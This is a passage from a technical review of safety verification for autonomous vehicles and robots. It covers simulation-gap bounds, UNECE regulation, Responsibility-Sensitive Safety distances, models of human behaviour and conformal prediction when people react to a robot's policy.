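The network's own bound in the first direction is at most 0.11 metres, so the extension accounts for nearly two thirds of the total bound, which is up to 0.31 metres. At its top speed of 1 m/s, the robot moves only 0.30 metres in each direction during one 0.3-second step. Where the total bound reaches 0.31 metres, no command can guarantee any progress in the first direction.

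Denser samples would tighten the bound, but the stated spacing already requires at least 186 million combinations of state and command. Halving the spacing would require 16 times as many, about 3 billion. A smoother network with a smaller L₁ would also tighten it, since L₁ accounts for most of the added terms, but the network would fit the measured gap less closely.

Sangeerth and Jagtap describe their guarantee as formal, but they estimate the constants L₂ₓ and L₂ᵤ from data. If the gap changes faster between samples than these estimates allow, the bound may be too small there. For instance, friction can change abruptly at the edge of an oil stain, and no finite constant can bound the rate of change at a jump.

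### When the simulator gives a different result each time

Many simulators add random noise to sensors and motors, so the same command can lead to different next states. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026), Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap ran a controller based on an earlier gap function that ignored this randomness. In 1,000 Gazebo runs from the same starting point, the simulated robot, a TurtleBot, hit an obstacle 44 times.

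Their new gap function limits the distance between the model's prediction and the average next state. For each sampled state and command, they run the simulator N = 1,000 times and take the mean. Chebyshev's inequality states that this mean is off by more than δ with probability at most

variance / (N δ²).

They add δ to the bound as a margin and extend it to unseen states with Lipschitz constants as before. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same starting point, so with 95% confidence its collision rate from there is below 0.3%.

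The theorem covers only the average path, with a stated confidence of 95.95%, so it is a weaker guarantee than this result might suggest. An average path can be safe when the individual paths are not. If half of all runs veer left into one obstacle and half veer right into another, their average passes safely between the two. The researchers leave guarantees for the actual path to future work.

The published figures for the TurtleBot do not support even the guarantee about the average. The robot moves at up to 1 m/s and each step lasts 0.01 seconds, so it can drive at most 1 centimetre per step. The printed bound on the disturbance is about 11 centimetres per step, while the paper's formula and printed constants give about 2. Either bound allows disturbances larger than the robot's own movement, which could push it into any obstacle whatever the controller did.

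The stated confidence has a similar problem. For the robot's first coordinate, Chebyshev's inequality gives an error probability of 7% with the printed variance of 0.007 and margin of 0.01, but the paper reports 0.28%. Recalculating all the terms this way lowers the overall confidence from 95.95% to about 57%. Chebyshev's inequality also applies to one state and command at a time, but the bound has to hold for all the states and commands along a path.

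Finally, covering the robot's states at the stated spacing takes at least 4.9 million samples. Simulating each of the 441 commands 1,000 times from every sample would take over two trillion steps, far more than a desktop computer could run in the reported 8.7 hours. The thousand runs without a collision are good evidence that the new controller is better in Gazebo, but they do not amount to a certificate.

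### From one simulator to the real robot

In both papers the reference system is itself a simulator. The gap that matters on a real floor has two parts:

| real − model | ≤ | real − simulator | + | simulator − model |.

The gap functions bound only the second part. The first, which Fremont and colleagues tried to measure at GoMentum, has no bound here. Both papers assume that the simulator closely resembles reality and leave measurements on real robots to future work.

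The same method works in principle with a physical robot as the reference, but no laboratory can run 186 million trials on one. Engineers would need far fewer samples if they could show from physics that the gap depends on only one or two variables, such as speed and load. They would then rely on that argument for every variable they had left out.

A robot can check the bound while it works. After each step, it can test whether the measured new state lies within γ of the state the model predicts from the previous state and the command. If the measurements are right, a violation proves that the bound does not hold in the real world. The check detects a deviation only after it has happened, though perhaps in time to stop the robot. It also tests only the states that the robot visits.

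### Evidence that regulators require

Simulation is now part of the official evidence for driverless vehicles. On 24 June 2026, the vehicle-regulation forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists it as UN Regulation No. 185. The regulation covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light vehicles.

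UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria. They also need an audited safety management system for the vehicle's whole life cycle. The regulation requires a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and continued monitoring once the vehicles are in service.

The forum has also drafted a parallel Global Technical Regulation, which calls for virtual, track and real-traffic tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft from March, explains that the regulation relies on this kind of safety assurance instead of explicit performance figures. A draft guidance document for both regulations discusses frameworks for judging whether a simulation is credible, but GlobalAutoRegs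 notes that the guidance adds no new obligations.

According to Lambertenghi and colleagues' mapping, earlier UNECE guidelines on testing automated driving recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any extrapolation beyond the scenarios compared. Justifying the extrapolation is harder than making the comparison. GoMentum provided a comparison for seven cases, but someone would still have to argue from those to the other 1,287. A gap function makes such an argument explicit because its Lipschitz constant determines how far each measurement can be extrapolated, and an assessor can ask where that constant came from.

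Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, also combines checks of the simulation model with physical tests. Its virtual-testing protocol allows idealised perception within the specified procedure, so the simulated car may receive the true positions of objects. This is reasonable for testing how a car brakes or steers after it detects an object, but it cannot show whether the car will detect the object, and detection is where the lidar system went wrong in the small-car experiment.

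## Should people be modelled by what they might do or by what they usually do?

At GoMentum, Fremont and colleagues chose when the pedestrian dummy set off and how long it hesitated. On a public road, pedestrians and drivers make these choices themselves, and an environment model has to represent those choices.

The choice of method makes a large difference when modelling how a driver brakes. *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors* (Jin, 2025) gives about 1.67 m/s² as a comfortable braking rate and about 9 m/s² as the emergency rate on a dry road. At these rates, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 120 metres to stop comfortably and 22 metres in an emergency. A car behind it can always plan for a 22-metre stop, in case the driver brakes that hard, or it can rely on an estimate of how rarely drivers do so. It can also start from such an estimate and rely on it less when the driver's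 actions do not fit.

### Every place a person could reach

Set-based prediction models people using only limits on their movement. A program takes a person's current position and speed, along with their maximum speed and acceleration, and calculates every position they could occupy at each future moment. The self-driving car then picks a path that avoids all of these positions.

Suppose another car travels at 20 m/s and can speed up or brake at no more than 8 m/s². After t seconds (up to 2.5, when a car braking fully would stop), it has moved between 20t − 4t² and 20t + 4t² metres. The range of possible positions is 8 metres long after one second and 32 metres after two, so the method is practical only for short predictions.

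Pedestrians are a harder case because they can start moving in any direction. Suppose one stands 3 metres from the path of a self-driving car and can run at 3 m/s. The car reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s². To be safe whenever the pedestrian starts running, the car must always be able to either stop before reaching them or get past within one second. Its stopping distance at speed v is 0.5v + v²/16 metres, which can't exceed the v metres it covers in one second. The car can therefore travel at no more than 8 m/s (18 miles per hour), even if we ignore its length. If the pedestrian stands 1.5 metres away, no speed is low enough. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

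Developers leave some human behaviour out of the environment model. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) explains that Althoff and co-workers calculate reachable areas but exclude behaviour that would make the other road user solely responsible for an accident. This also changes the property being verified, Φ, from a guarantee that the car will avoid every collision to a guarantee that it will not cause one within the next second or two.

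Such exclusions can remove the people a car most needs to consider. Elaine Herzberg was crossing away from a crosswalk in Tempe, so a model that excluded such crossings would have left her out. A cautious developer would drop each exclusion as soon as the sensors detected somebody violating it.

### A following distance with a proof

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, also aim to prevent only the accidents that the car would cause. They worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. They point out that a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot guarantee that the cars around it won't hit it. RSS therefore requires a car never to cause an accident and to allow for reasonable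 mistakes by others.

RSS formalises five rules of ordinary driving. A driver should not run into the car ahead, cut in recklessly, insist on the right of way or drive carelessly where visibility is poor. A driver who can avoid an accident without causing another must do so.

For two cars in one lane, the first rule becomes a minimum distance between the front of the rear car and the back of the car ahead:

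d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + ρa)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B),

or zero if this expression is negative. The symbols are:

- vᵣ and v_f, the speeds of the rear car and the front car;
- ρ (rho), the rear car's response time;
- a, the most that the rear car may accelerate during that time;
- b, the least that the rear car will brake afterwards;
- B, the most that the front car will brake.

The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it brakes, the next is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. With both cars at 20 m/s, ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s²,

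d = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres.

The proof that this distance is enough assumes that b is smaller than B. After the two cars reach the same speed, the front car is slower and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula keeps it from falling below zero in both cases.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to a whole journey by induction. They call a situation dangerous when the gap is below d. The rear car must then respond properly, accelerating by at most a during the response time and then braking by at least b until the danger has passed or it has stopped. It may not set off again while the situation is dangerous. Each dangerous period therefore ends without a collision, and the next one begins from a safe gap.

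The car can apply the rules to each other vehicle separately and obey the strictest limit. This works because RSS never requires a car to speed up to escape a vehicle behind it, a requirement that could conflict with the need to brake for one in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked proof of the rule for following another car, and translates the verified model into Python code to compare simulated cars with it.

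The guarantee depends heavily on B. If the front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s², its braking distance is at least 33 metres instead of 25, and the rear car may follow at 35 metres instead of 43.

| Hardest braking assumed for the front car (B) | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 34.8 m |
| 8 m/s² | 43.2 m |
| 9 m/s² | 45.9 m |
| No limit | 68.2 m |

If a car follows at 34.8 metres and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² after all, the proof no longer applies. In the worst case, the rear car hits the stationary front car at about 8 m/s, or 18 miles per hour. Even 8 m/s² is below Jin's figure for emergency braking, and if the front car brakes that hard, a gap of 43.2 metres could be almost 3 metres too short. A collision would still require the rear car to accelerate during its response time and then brake at only 4 m/s², so there is some slack whenever the rear car accelerates less or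 brakes harder than the formula assumes.

A very high B makes the proof cover more drivers but makes the car less practical in traffic. If there is no limit on how hard the vehicle in front might brake, the car has to treat it as if it were standing still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider incompatible with normal traffic. Jin lists 1.6 seconds as a typical minimum time gap between cars, which at 20 m/s is about 32 to 35 metres. A self-driving car that leaves 43 metres gives other drivers more room to pull in ahead of it, and each time they do, it has to fall back again.

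### Who decides what is reasonable?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these limits, because the limits determine what one driver may assume about another. The standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022, was written by a working group with many members from industry. For a set of common driving scenarios, it lists the assumptions about "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour that a safety model must include, such as how fast other road users may travel, how hard they may brake and how long they may take to respond. It mainly specifies which quantities need a limit and leaves most of the values open, so two manufacturers could both follow it while one sets B to 6 m/s² and the other to 8 m/s².

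UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. Its guidance uses a competent and careful human driver as the standard, and the automated system should avoid any collision that this driver could avoid. The driver is assumed to take 0.4 seconds to recognise a risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking and 0.6 seconds more to reach full braking of 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s². The governments represented in the United Nations' vehicle-regulation forum set both the standard and these figures.

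In the earlier cut-in example, the self-driving car travels at 20 m/s and the other car at a steady 15 m/s. Once the cut-in becomes recognisable, the competent driver would close about 9 metres before matching the other car's speed. By this measure, a collision after a cut-in at 12 metres is preventable, but one after a cut-in at 6 metres is not.

A standard of this kind defines what the system has to cope with, but it does not limit what people do. Cut-ins at 6 metres may still be common on some roads. A computer that reacts in half a second might also avoid collisions that the competent driver could not, so a manufacturer who designed only for the cases that driver could prevent might miss some that the system could avoid.

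### People who usually choose well

Bounds do not show which of the permitted actions a person is likely to take. A noisy-rational model assigns each action u in a situation x a value Q(x, u) and assumes that people choose better actions more often, but not always:

P(u | x) = exp(β Q(x, u)) / Σ exp(β Q(x, u′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions u′ that the person could take. The number β (beta) determines how strongly value affects choice. If β is 0, all actions are equally likely, and as β grows, the person almost always picks the best one.

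*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses this model for someone walking to a known place. The value of a step is minus the sum of its length and the distance then left to the goal. Suppose the goal is 10 metres ahead and each step is 1 metre long. A step towards it has the value −(1 + 9) = −10, a step sideways about −11.05, and a step back −(1 + 11) = −12. With β = 1, the person is about 3 times as likely to step forwards as sideways and 7 times as likely to step forwards as back. With β = 3, the ratios are about 23 and 403.

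In most applications, nobody knows the values in advance, so engineers infer them from recordings, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. They describe the value as a weighted sum of features, such as progress, smoothness and distance from other road users, and an algorithm finds the weights that make the recorded actions most probable. For example, if pedestrians at a certain kerb wait four times out of five, then β times the difference in value between waiting and crossing must be ln 4, or about 1.39. These recordings determine only the product, so a modeller cannot tell a strong preference in a careless person from a weak preference in a careful one.

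A model fitted in this way gives every listed action some probability, including actions that appear in no recording. But the probability of a rare action comes from the formula, not from evidence. With β = 3, the formula makes turning back 403 times less likely than walking on. Someone who has just remembered that they left the oven on will turn back, but the model underestimates this chance because it does not include their real goal.

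### Drivers in a simulator

*Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior* (Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2014) models drivers without assigning values to their actions. Volunteers drove four courses in a car simulator while a phone application prompted them to answer calls and texts. This produced over an hour of training data. The researchers recorded the steering angle every 30 milliseconds and tracked the driver's arms with a Kinect video-game camera.

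They then built the model in four steps:

1. An algorithm sorted the recordings into 50 groups by the road and obstacles in the next four seconds, and divided each group into three by the driver's posture in the past two. This gave 150 modes.
2. For each mode, the steering that drivers had actually done in the following 1.2 seconds became the prediction. A simple model of a car at 60 miles per hour converted it into paths.
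3. The researchers classified the paths as staying in the lane, changing lanes or leaving the road. The share of each became a transition probability.
4. They added uncertainty around these probabilities and linked the modes into a model of a longer stretch of road, with separate states for attentive and distracted driving.

The result is a Markov chain with uncertain probabilities, which the group checked with the polynomial-time method of Puggelli and colleagues. They could check, for instance, whether a distracted driver's highest probability of leaving the road is above 90%. They report that the model correctly predicted quantitative aspects of a person's driving in each state of attention.

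Sadigh and colleagues represented uncertainty in two ways. The first, which they used as a baseline, was too optimistic. For an observed share p and a chosen "confidence level" of 95%, it used the interval from 0.95p to 1.05p, regardless of the amount of data. For a manoeuvre that occurred 3 times in 100, this interval runs from 2.85% to 3.15%, while the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.6% to 8.5%. A manoeuvre that never occurred gets a probability of exactly zero. They preferred the second method, which accepts every distribution that makes the recorded counts sufficiently likely.

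There was also little data for each mode. An hour contains 3,000 periods of 1.2 seconds, an average of 20 for each of the 150 modes. If drivers never leave the road in 20 independent trials, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability of leaving it is below 14%.

More recordings of ordinary driving may not solve this problem. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often a self-driving car would have an accident from the rate at which hazards arise and the rate at which the car overlooks them. The hazard rates came from recordings of human drivers, with braking of at least 2 m/s², a threshold from IEEE 2846, counted as the response to a hazard. Fast cars began to brake while staying fast 2,870 times on open stretches between intersections, but only twice inside intersections.

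Popov and colleagues use these two cases to estimate a rate of 1,800 per hour spent in that state. If the times until braking follow an exponential distribution, as they do in the model, two cases are compatible with any rate from about 220 to 5,000 per hour. The state is also one of those from which a serious accident can occur in the model. Still, they need a model with probabilities to calculate the accident rate they want, because an RSS proof contains no information about how often drivers exceed its limits.

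### Tired, distracted and overloaded people

The driver model of Sadigh and colleagues treats people as attentive if they have both hands on the wheel and as distracted if they hold or use a phone. A driver who daydreams with both hands on the wheel therefore counts as attentive. Other mental states present the same difficulty, because no sensor measures them directly.

*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) reviews how aviation researchers model people. Wang and Pinto treat workload, trust, boredom, complacency, vigilance and situational awareness as hidden states, which affect what a pilot does but which an observer has to infer. They distinguish descriptive models, which explain behaviour in words, from computational models, which simulate it, and formal models, which allow proofs. Safety analyses have traditionally included the operator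 only as someone who limits the harm when equipment fails, and Wang and Pinto want them to include the operator's own failures too.

Workload has no generally accepted formal definition, but most researchers compare the mental resources a task needs with those the person has available. Early theories assumed a single pool of resources. The prevailing theory divides resources by sense (such as sight or hearing), by stage (perceiving, processing or acting) and by type of material (spatial or verbal). Performance suffers when a task overloads any one of these resources. A pilot watching a display may therefore have more capacity for a spoken warning than for a second display.

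Researchers estimate workload from task performance, people's own ratings or bodily measurements, and these measures can give conflicting results. Performance is especially ambiguous because it can get worse when workload is very low as well as when it is too high. A monitor that treated every error as a sign of overload might take work away from a bored pilot.

Many researchers use signal detection theory to study attention. They ask people to find a signal in a noisy display and record the speed and accuracy of their responses. From these data, they estimate how well a person distinguishes signal from noise and how readily the person reports a signal. A pilot who misses few warnings may simply respond to everything, and the error rate alone is not enough to detect this.

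Response time varies as well. Under the Hick–Hyman law, it grows with the information content of a choice, which is three times as high for eight equally likely options as for two. RSS and the proof by Jeannin and colleagues about aircraft advisories both use a fixed upper limit on response time. This is sound if the limit is high enough for a busy person with many options, but a limit measured on a rested volunteer with one task may be too low.

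A verifier can model fatigue like bad light on a taxiway, as a condition that persists and changes the error probabilities. Averaging over rested and tired people would then be misleading in the same way as averaging over bright and dark pictures. An aircraft can measure the light with a light meter, but any estimate of a pilot's fatigue has its own error rate.

### Trusting the model less after a surprise

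A robot may not need to identify why someone behaves unexpectedly, as long as it detects that its predictions have become unreliable. Fisac and colleagues do this by treating β as the robot's confidence in its model of the person, rather than as a measure of how rational the person is. A walker who avoids a coffee spill that the robot hasn't detected is behaving sensibly, but the robot should still lower β.

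The robot keeps a probability b(β) for each of about ten possible values of β. After seeing an action u, it applies Bayes' rule:

new b(β) = P(u | x; β) b(β) / Σ P(u | x; β′) b(β′),

where the sum runs over all the possible values β′.

Suppose a person can take one of two actions, worth 1 and 0, and β is equally likely to be 3 or 0.5. The person takes the worse action.

1. If β is 3, the probability of the worse action is 1 / (1 + e³) = 0.047.
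2. If β is 0.5, it is 1 / (1 + e^0.5) = 0.378.
3. The new probability that β is 0.5 is therefore 0.378 / (0.378 + 0.047) = 0.89.

The robot now gives the worse action a 34% probability next time, up from 21%, so it leaves more room. Confidence returns more slowly, since the person must take the better action five times in a row before the probability that β is 0.5 falls back below one half.

The robot also adapts more slowly if it has watched the person behave predictably for a long time. If it then gives β = 0.5 a probability of only 1%, one surprise raises this to 7%, a second to 39% and a third to 84%. By then the person may already be in the robot's way. Fisac and colleagues reduce this delay by moving the probabilities closer to equal between observations, so that old evidence counts for less.

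The test of the method used 48 recorded walks by 16 people and a simulated small quadcopter flying through the same space. One version of the quadcopter updated β, one kept it at 10 and one kept it at 0.05. All three did about equally well when people walked straight to a known goal. When people walked around a spill that was missing from the quadcopter's map, the updating version kept farther away from them than the other two did and arrived sooner. When people headed for an unknown goal, the distances were similar, but the updating version was several seconds faster.

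Fisac and colleagues call the result a probabilistic safety certificate, but one approximation makes it weaker than a guarantee. The planner takes the highest collision probability at any single moment as the probability for the whole path, and rejects the path if that value exceeds 1%. If the risks at ten moments were 1% each and independent, the total would be 9.6%. A walking person's successive positions are closely related, so the true figure is probably lower, but it cannot be lower than the planner's estimate. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to correct it.

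A low β also widens the prediction only within the actions that the model contains. The modelled person walks at roughly their recent speed or stands still, so the prediction does not include a sudden sprint, even when the direction is very uncertain.

Speed also matters, because the robot has to update its beliefs and predictions while it moves. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) continues this line of work by using hardware to accelerate the inference.

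### The worst of the plausible actions

Another way to use a model of tendencies is to let it decide only which actions are plausible, and then to plan for the worst of them. Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, keep every action whose probability (strictly, its probability density) under the robot's current beliefs is at least δ (delta):

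U = { u : P(u | current position and beliefs) ≥ δ }.

The method calculates every position the person could reach through actions in U, ignoring all other differences in probability. Because each predicted action would also change the robot's beliefs, the calculation tracks those beliefs along with the person's position. If δ is 0, the result is ordinary set-based prediction. A larger δ shrinks the predicted set and makes the robot less cautious.

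In the main example from Bansal and colleagues, the robot's model assumes a person is walking to one of two goals, but the person walks straight ahead between them. In simulation, a robot that used ordinary Bayesian predictions collided with the person. The new method avoided the collision because it treated walking straight ahead as plausible. Bansal and colleagues also demonstrated the method on a real wheeled robot with a human participant.

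The two predictions differ because a path made up of moderately likely actions can itself be unlikely. Suppose each step straight ahead has a probability of 0.3. Five such steps in a row have a probability of 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, so a planner that ignores any path below 1% would discard this one. With δ = 0.2, the path stays in the set because each step's probability is above δ.

The guarantee that the set contains every position the person can reach still assumes that each of their actions has a probability of at least δ under their true goal, and that the robot's beliefs are good enough to recognise those actions as plausible. It does not cover a person who does something the model considers very unlikely. Someone has to choose δ, as with B in the RSS formula, but δ is arguably harder to choose well because it has a meaning only within one particular model of behaviour, whereas engineers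 can measure how hard cars brake.

The same calculation can show how long a robot should remain cautious. In one example, the robot is initially 90% confident that a person is moving at random, when the person is actually walking straight. It needs between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to become 90% confident of the truth, depending on how clearly the person's movements reveal it. The robot can plan for both possibilities during that time and become less cautious afterwards. *A Robust Control Framework for Human Motion Prediction* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) developed the approach further, including for people who change their goal on the way.

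### Bounds and likely paths on the same road

*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) compared the two kinds of prediction in a motorway simulator. The large language model GPT-4o proposed up to three driving actions in order of preference, and a verifier accepted the first one it could show to be safe. If none passed, the car braked. The verifier considered only the other vehicles' most likely paths in some runs, and every position those vehicles could reach with accelerations of up to 12 m/s² in others. *SANDRA* also tested both versions with German traffic rules added to the check.

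Each version had 30 runs in each of three traffic settings. The table gives all results in the same order of settings.

| What the verifier considered | Runs without a collision | Average distance in completed runs | Steps, out of 30, without unjustified hard braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely paths | 83%, 73%, 83% | 114, 94, 99 m | 22, 20, 21 |
| All reachable positions | 100%, 100%, 100% | 114, 89, 86 m | 16, 14, 14 |
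| Most likely paths and traffic rules | 100%, 97%, 100% | 84, 68, 73 m | 27, 26, 27 |
| All reachable positions and traffic rules | 100%, 100%, 100% | 86, 70, 72 m | 25, 24, 23 |

Planning for all reachable positions eliminated the collisions and shortened the distance travelled by between 1% and 12%, so the car did not freeze. But the comparison favoured bounds for several reasons. The "most likely path" assumed that each vehicle would keep its present speed, which is a much cruder model of tendencies than a noisy-rational one. The simulated drivers followed a standard car-following model, so none drove recklessly enough to test the limit of 12 m/s². The verifier also used a horizon of only 1.6 seconds for reachable positions, compared with 3 seconds for the likely paths. At 20 m/s and with accelerations of up to 12 m/s², a car's possible positions already span 31 metres after 1.6 seconds.

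Adding traffic rules made the likely paths almost as safe, cutting collisions from 18 to one in 90 runs. One of those rules requires the car to keep enough distance to stop if the car ahead brakes suddenly, and Lin and colleagues express it with a formula much like that of RSS. So the likely paths became safe mainly with the help of a bound. The rules also reduced the distance travelled by about a quarter, although the researchers attribute much of the extra braking to a simulator that often started the car too close to others.

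Without the rules, the car that planned for all reachable positions broke the ban on unjustified hard braking in about half of all steps. The simulated drivers behind it always followed their car-following model, but real drivers may not expect a car to brake for something that does not happen. Jin argues that automated cars should accelerate and brake much like human drivers, because a car that surprises other drivers can cause rear-end collisions.

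## What happens when people respond to the system?

Suppose engineers recorded how often people cut in ahead of a self-driving car that left a gap of 30 metres, and used that rate to verify a new version that leaves 43 metres. The larger gap changes how often people cut in, so the recorded rate no longer applies.

When people respond to the system, E depends on S. A model of people fitted to recordings made around one controller may be false around another, even if the road, the weather and the people stay the same. Verification makes this hard to avoid, because engineers usually change the controller when they receive a counterexample, and their recordings then describe how people behaved around the old version. The change doesn't affect physical limits, such as how hard other cars can brake, but it may affect the probabilities of human choices.

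### A margin from past errors

Conformal prediction shows this failure clearly. It is a statistical method that uses a predictor's past errors to calculate a margin for its next one. It works with any predictor, including a neural network, and needs no model of how people move. Engineers choose a permitted probability of a miss, α, and record the predictor's error in n cases. The margin q is the k-th smallest of these errors, where

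k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Suppose a robot has predicted the paths of nine pedestrians, and its largest error on each path was 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.4 metres. With α = 0.2, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the margin is the eighth smallest error, 0.9 metres. The next pedestrian will stay within 0.9 metres of the predicted path with probability at least 80%.

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) give a short proof in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*. Leaving ties aside, the new error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it falls among the lowest eight with probability 8/10. A stricter target needs more data. For α = 0.05, k would be 10, but there is no tenth recorded error. That target requires at least 19 pedestrians.

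The proof requires the old and new errors to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from a fixed distribution satisfy this condition.

### How a new policy breaks the condition

A robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated a car and a pedestrian who reacts to it. The pedestrian normally walks at 0.5 m/s, but also moves away from the car, at 0.1 m/s when the car is 3 metres away and 0.5 m/s when it is 1 metre away. The researchers deliberately left this reaction out of the predictor.

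If the car keeps its distance while engineers collect the data, the prediction errors are small, and so is the margin calculated from them. A small margin lets the planner steer the car closer to the pedestrian, who then moves further from the predicted path than in any of the recordings. The new error is not exchangeable with the old ones. Engineers can calculate a larger margin from new recordings, but this changes the policy again, which changes the pedestrian's behaviour.

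A margin calculated only once was meant to contain 90% of the pedestrian's paths but contained almost none. The simulated pedestrian moves away from the car, so many of the errors were probably in a safe direction, and the result does not mean that the car nearly always hit the pedestrian.

### Four repairs

Researchers have proposed several repairs, which rest on different assumptions and give different guarantees.

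| Repair | Main assumption | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction-aware | A simulator reproduces people's reactions | The current plan, once plan and margin have settled |
| Adaptive | The robot observes its misses and keeps adjusting | The average miss rate over a long run |
| Iterated recalibration | Reactions are weak enough for the margin to settle | The settled policy |
| Adversarially robust | Engineers know a limit on how far people's paths can change | Each new policy, with a stated confidence |

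Huang and colleagues' interaction-aware robot makes a plan, simulates people reacting to it, calculates a margin from the prediction errors in that simulation and plans again. They tested it on 100 simulated trips through a crowd of ten. The margins contained a person's path over the next 1.25 seconds 93% of the time, compared with 85% for margins calculated in advance from crowds without a robot. Both exceeded the guaranteed minimum of 75%. The better coverage did not make the trips more successful. The robot reached its goal without a collision on 98% of trips, compared with 99% for the older method.

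The same crowd model generated the people in the robot's simulations and in the test, so the experiment could not show what happens when the reaction model is wrong. Huang and colleagues expect real people to be harder to handle. Their guaranteed probability of avoiding a collision also falls by 5 percentage points for each person at each of five time steps, so it reaches zero with four people.

Adaptive conformal prediction enlarges the margin after a miss and shrinks it after a success. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) uses this idea in a filter that makes a robot more cautious when human behaviour is uncertain. In Huang and colleagues' test, two adaptive versions reached 89% and 91% coverage. When the robot replanned at every step, the more cautious version reached 96%, compared with 90% for the interaction-aware method, but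 its trips averaged 13.0 seconds instead of 11.3.

An adaptive method can have a low average miss rate over the long run and still miss often during dangerous periods. A robot that misses on 50 of 1,000 steps meets a 5% limit even if all 50 misses occur during its few close encounters with people.

### Recalibrating until the margin settles

Engineers can also deploy a policy, collect new data, recalculate the margin and repeat. Suppose people react less to a car that keeps its distance, and the margin recalculated after deploying a car with margin r is 1.2 − 0.5r metres. Starting from zero, the successive margins are 1.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.75 metres, and they converge on 0.8. If the reaction is stronger and the recalculated margin is 1.76 − 1.2r, a car with a margin of 0.8 metres would still keep that margin. But starting from 0.7, the successive margins are 0.92, 0.66 and 0.97 metres, each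 further from 0.8 than the last.

In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) prove that the process converges if the product of two sensitivities is less than 1: how strongly people's behaviour affects the margin, and how strongly the margin affects their behaviour. Binny and Dixit also smooth the updates so that the policy changes gradually.

In their test with three simulated vehicles, all of which reacted to one another, the limit on misses was 10%:

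| Method | Misses | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated once | 40.4% | 2.3% |
| Recalibrated repeatedly | 11.0% | 1.0% |
| Recalibrated, with the predictor retrained each time | 7.1% | 0% |

In a test with two vehicles and a limit of 15%, the method that calibrated once instead set too large a margin. It missed only 0.3% of the time, but it was so cautious that it sometimes got stuck. It completed 90.5% of its runs, compared with 96.5% and 97% for the methods that calibrated repeatedly. Ignoring people's reactions therefore does not always make a margin too small.

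The guarantee applies only once the process has settled. In the three-vehicle test, the version without retraining appeared to settle after four rounds, but its margins began to change again when Binny and Dixit let it continue. They conclude that its fixed point is unstable.

### Allowing for the reaction in advance

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want every new policy to be safe from its first use. They assume that a change of policy can move people's paths by at most a known multiple of its size, and add that amount to the margin. The calculation is circular, because the new policy depends on the new margin. They resolve this with a number κ (kappa), which limits how far people's paths can shift for each metre of change in the margin. If the current margin is r and the latest data call for a smaller margin q, the new margin is

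(q + κr) / (1 + κ).

In a test with simulated quadcopters, r started at 8 metres, q was 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6. The formula gives (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 = 3.82 metres, which is the 1.31 metres that the data require plus 2.51 metres for the reaction to the new policy. After five updates, the margin was about 1 metre.

In the car-and-pedestrian test, the margin settled at about 0.78 metres, and coverage stayed at the 90% target throughout. Recalibrating without the extra allowance made coverage fall almost to zero in the early rounds before it recovered. The quadcopter test is weaker evidence because all the methods avoided every collision. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves and hardly reacted to changes in policy.

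The proof of convergence requires κ to be below 1/3, so it does not cover the quadcopters, although their margin did settle. The safety guarantee allows any κ below 1, but its stated confidence is only 95% for each round. If the rounds were independent, the confidence that 20 rounds were all safe could be as low as 36%.

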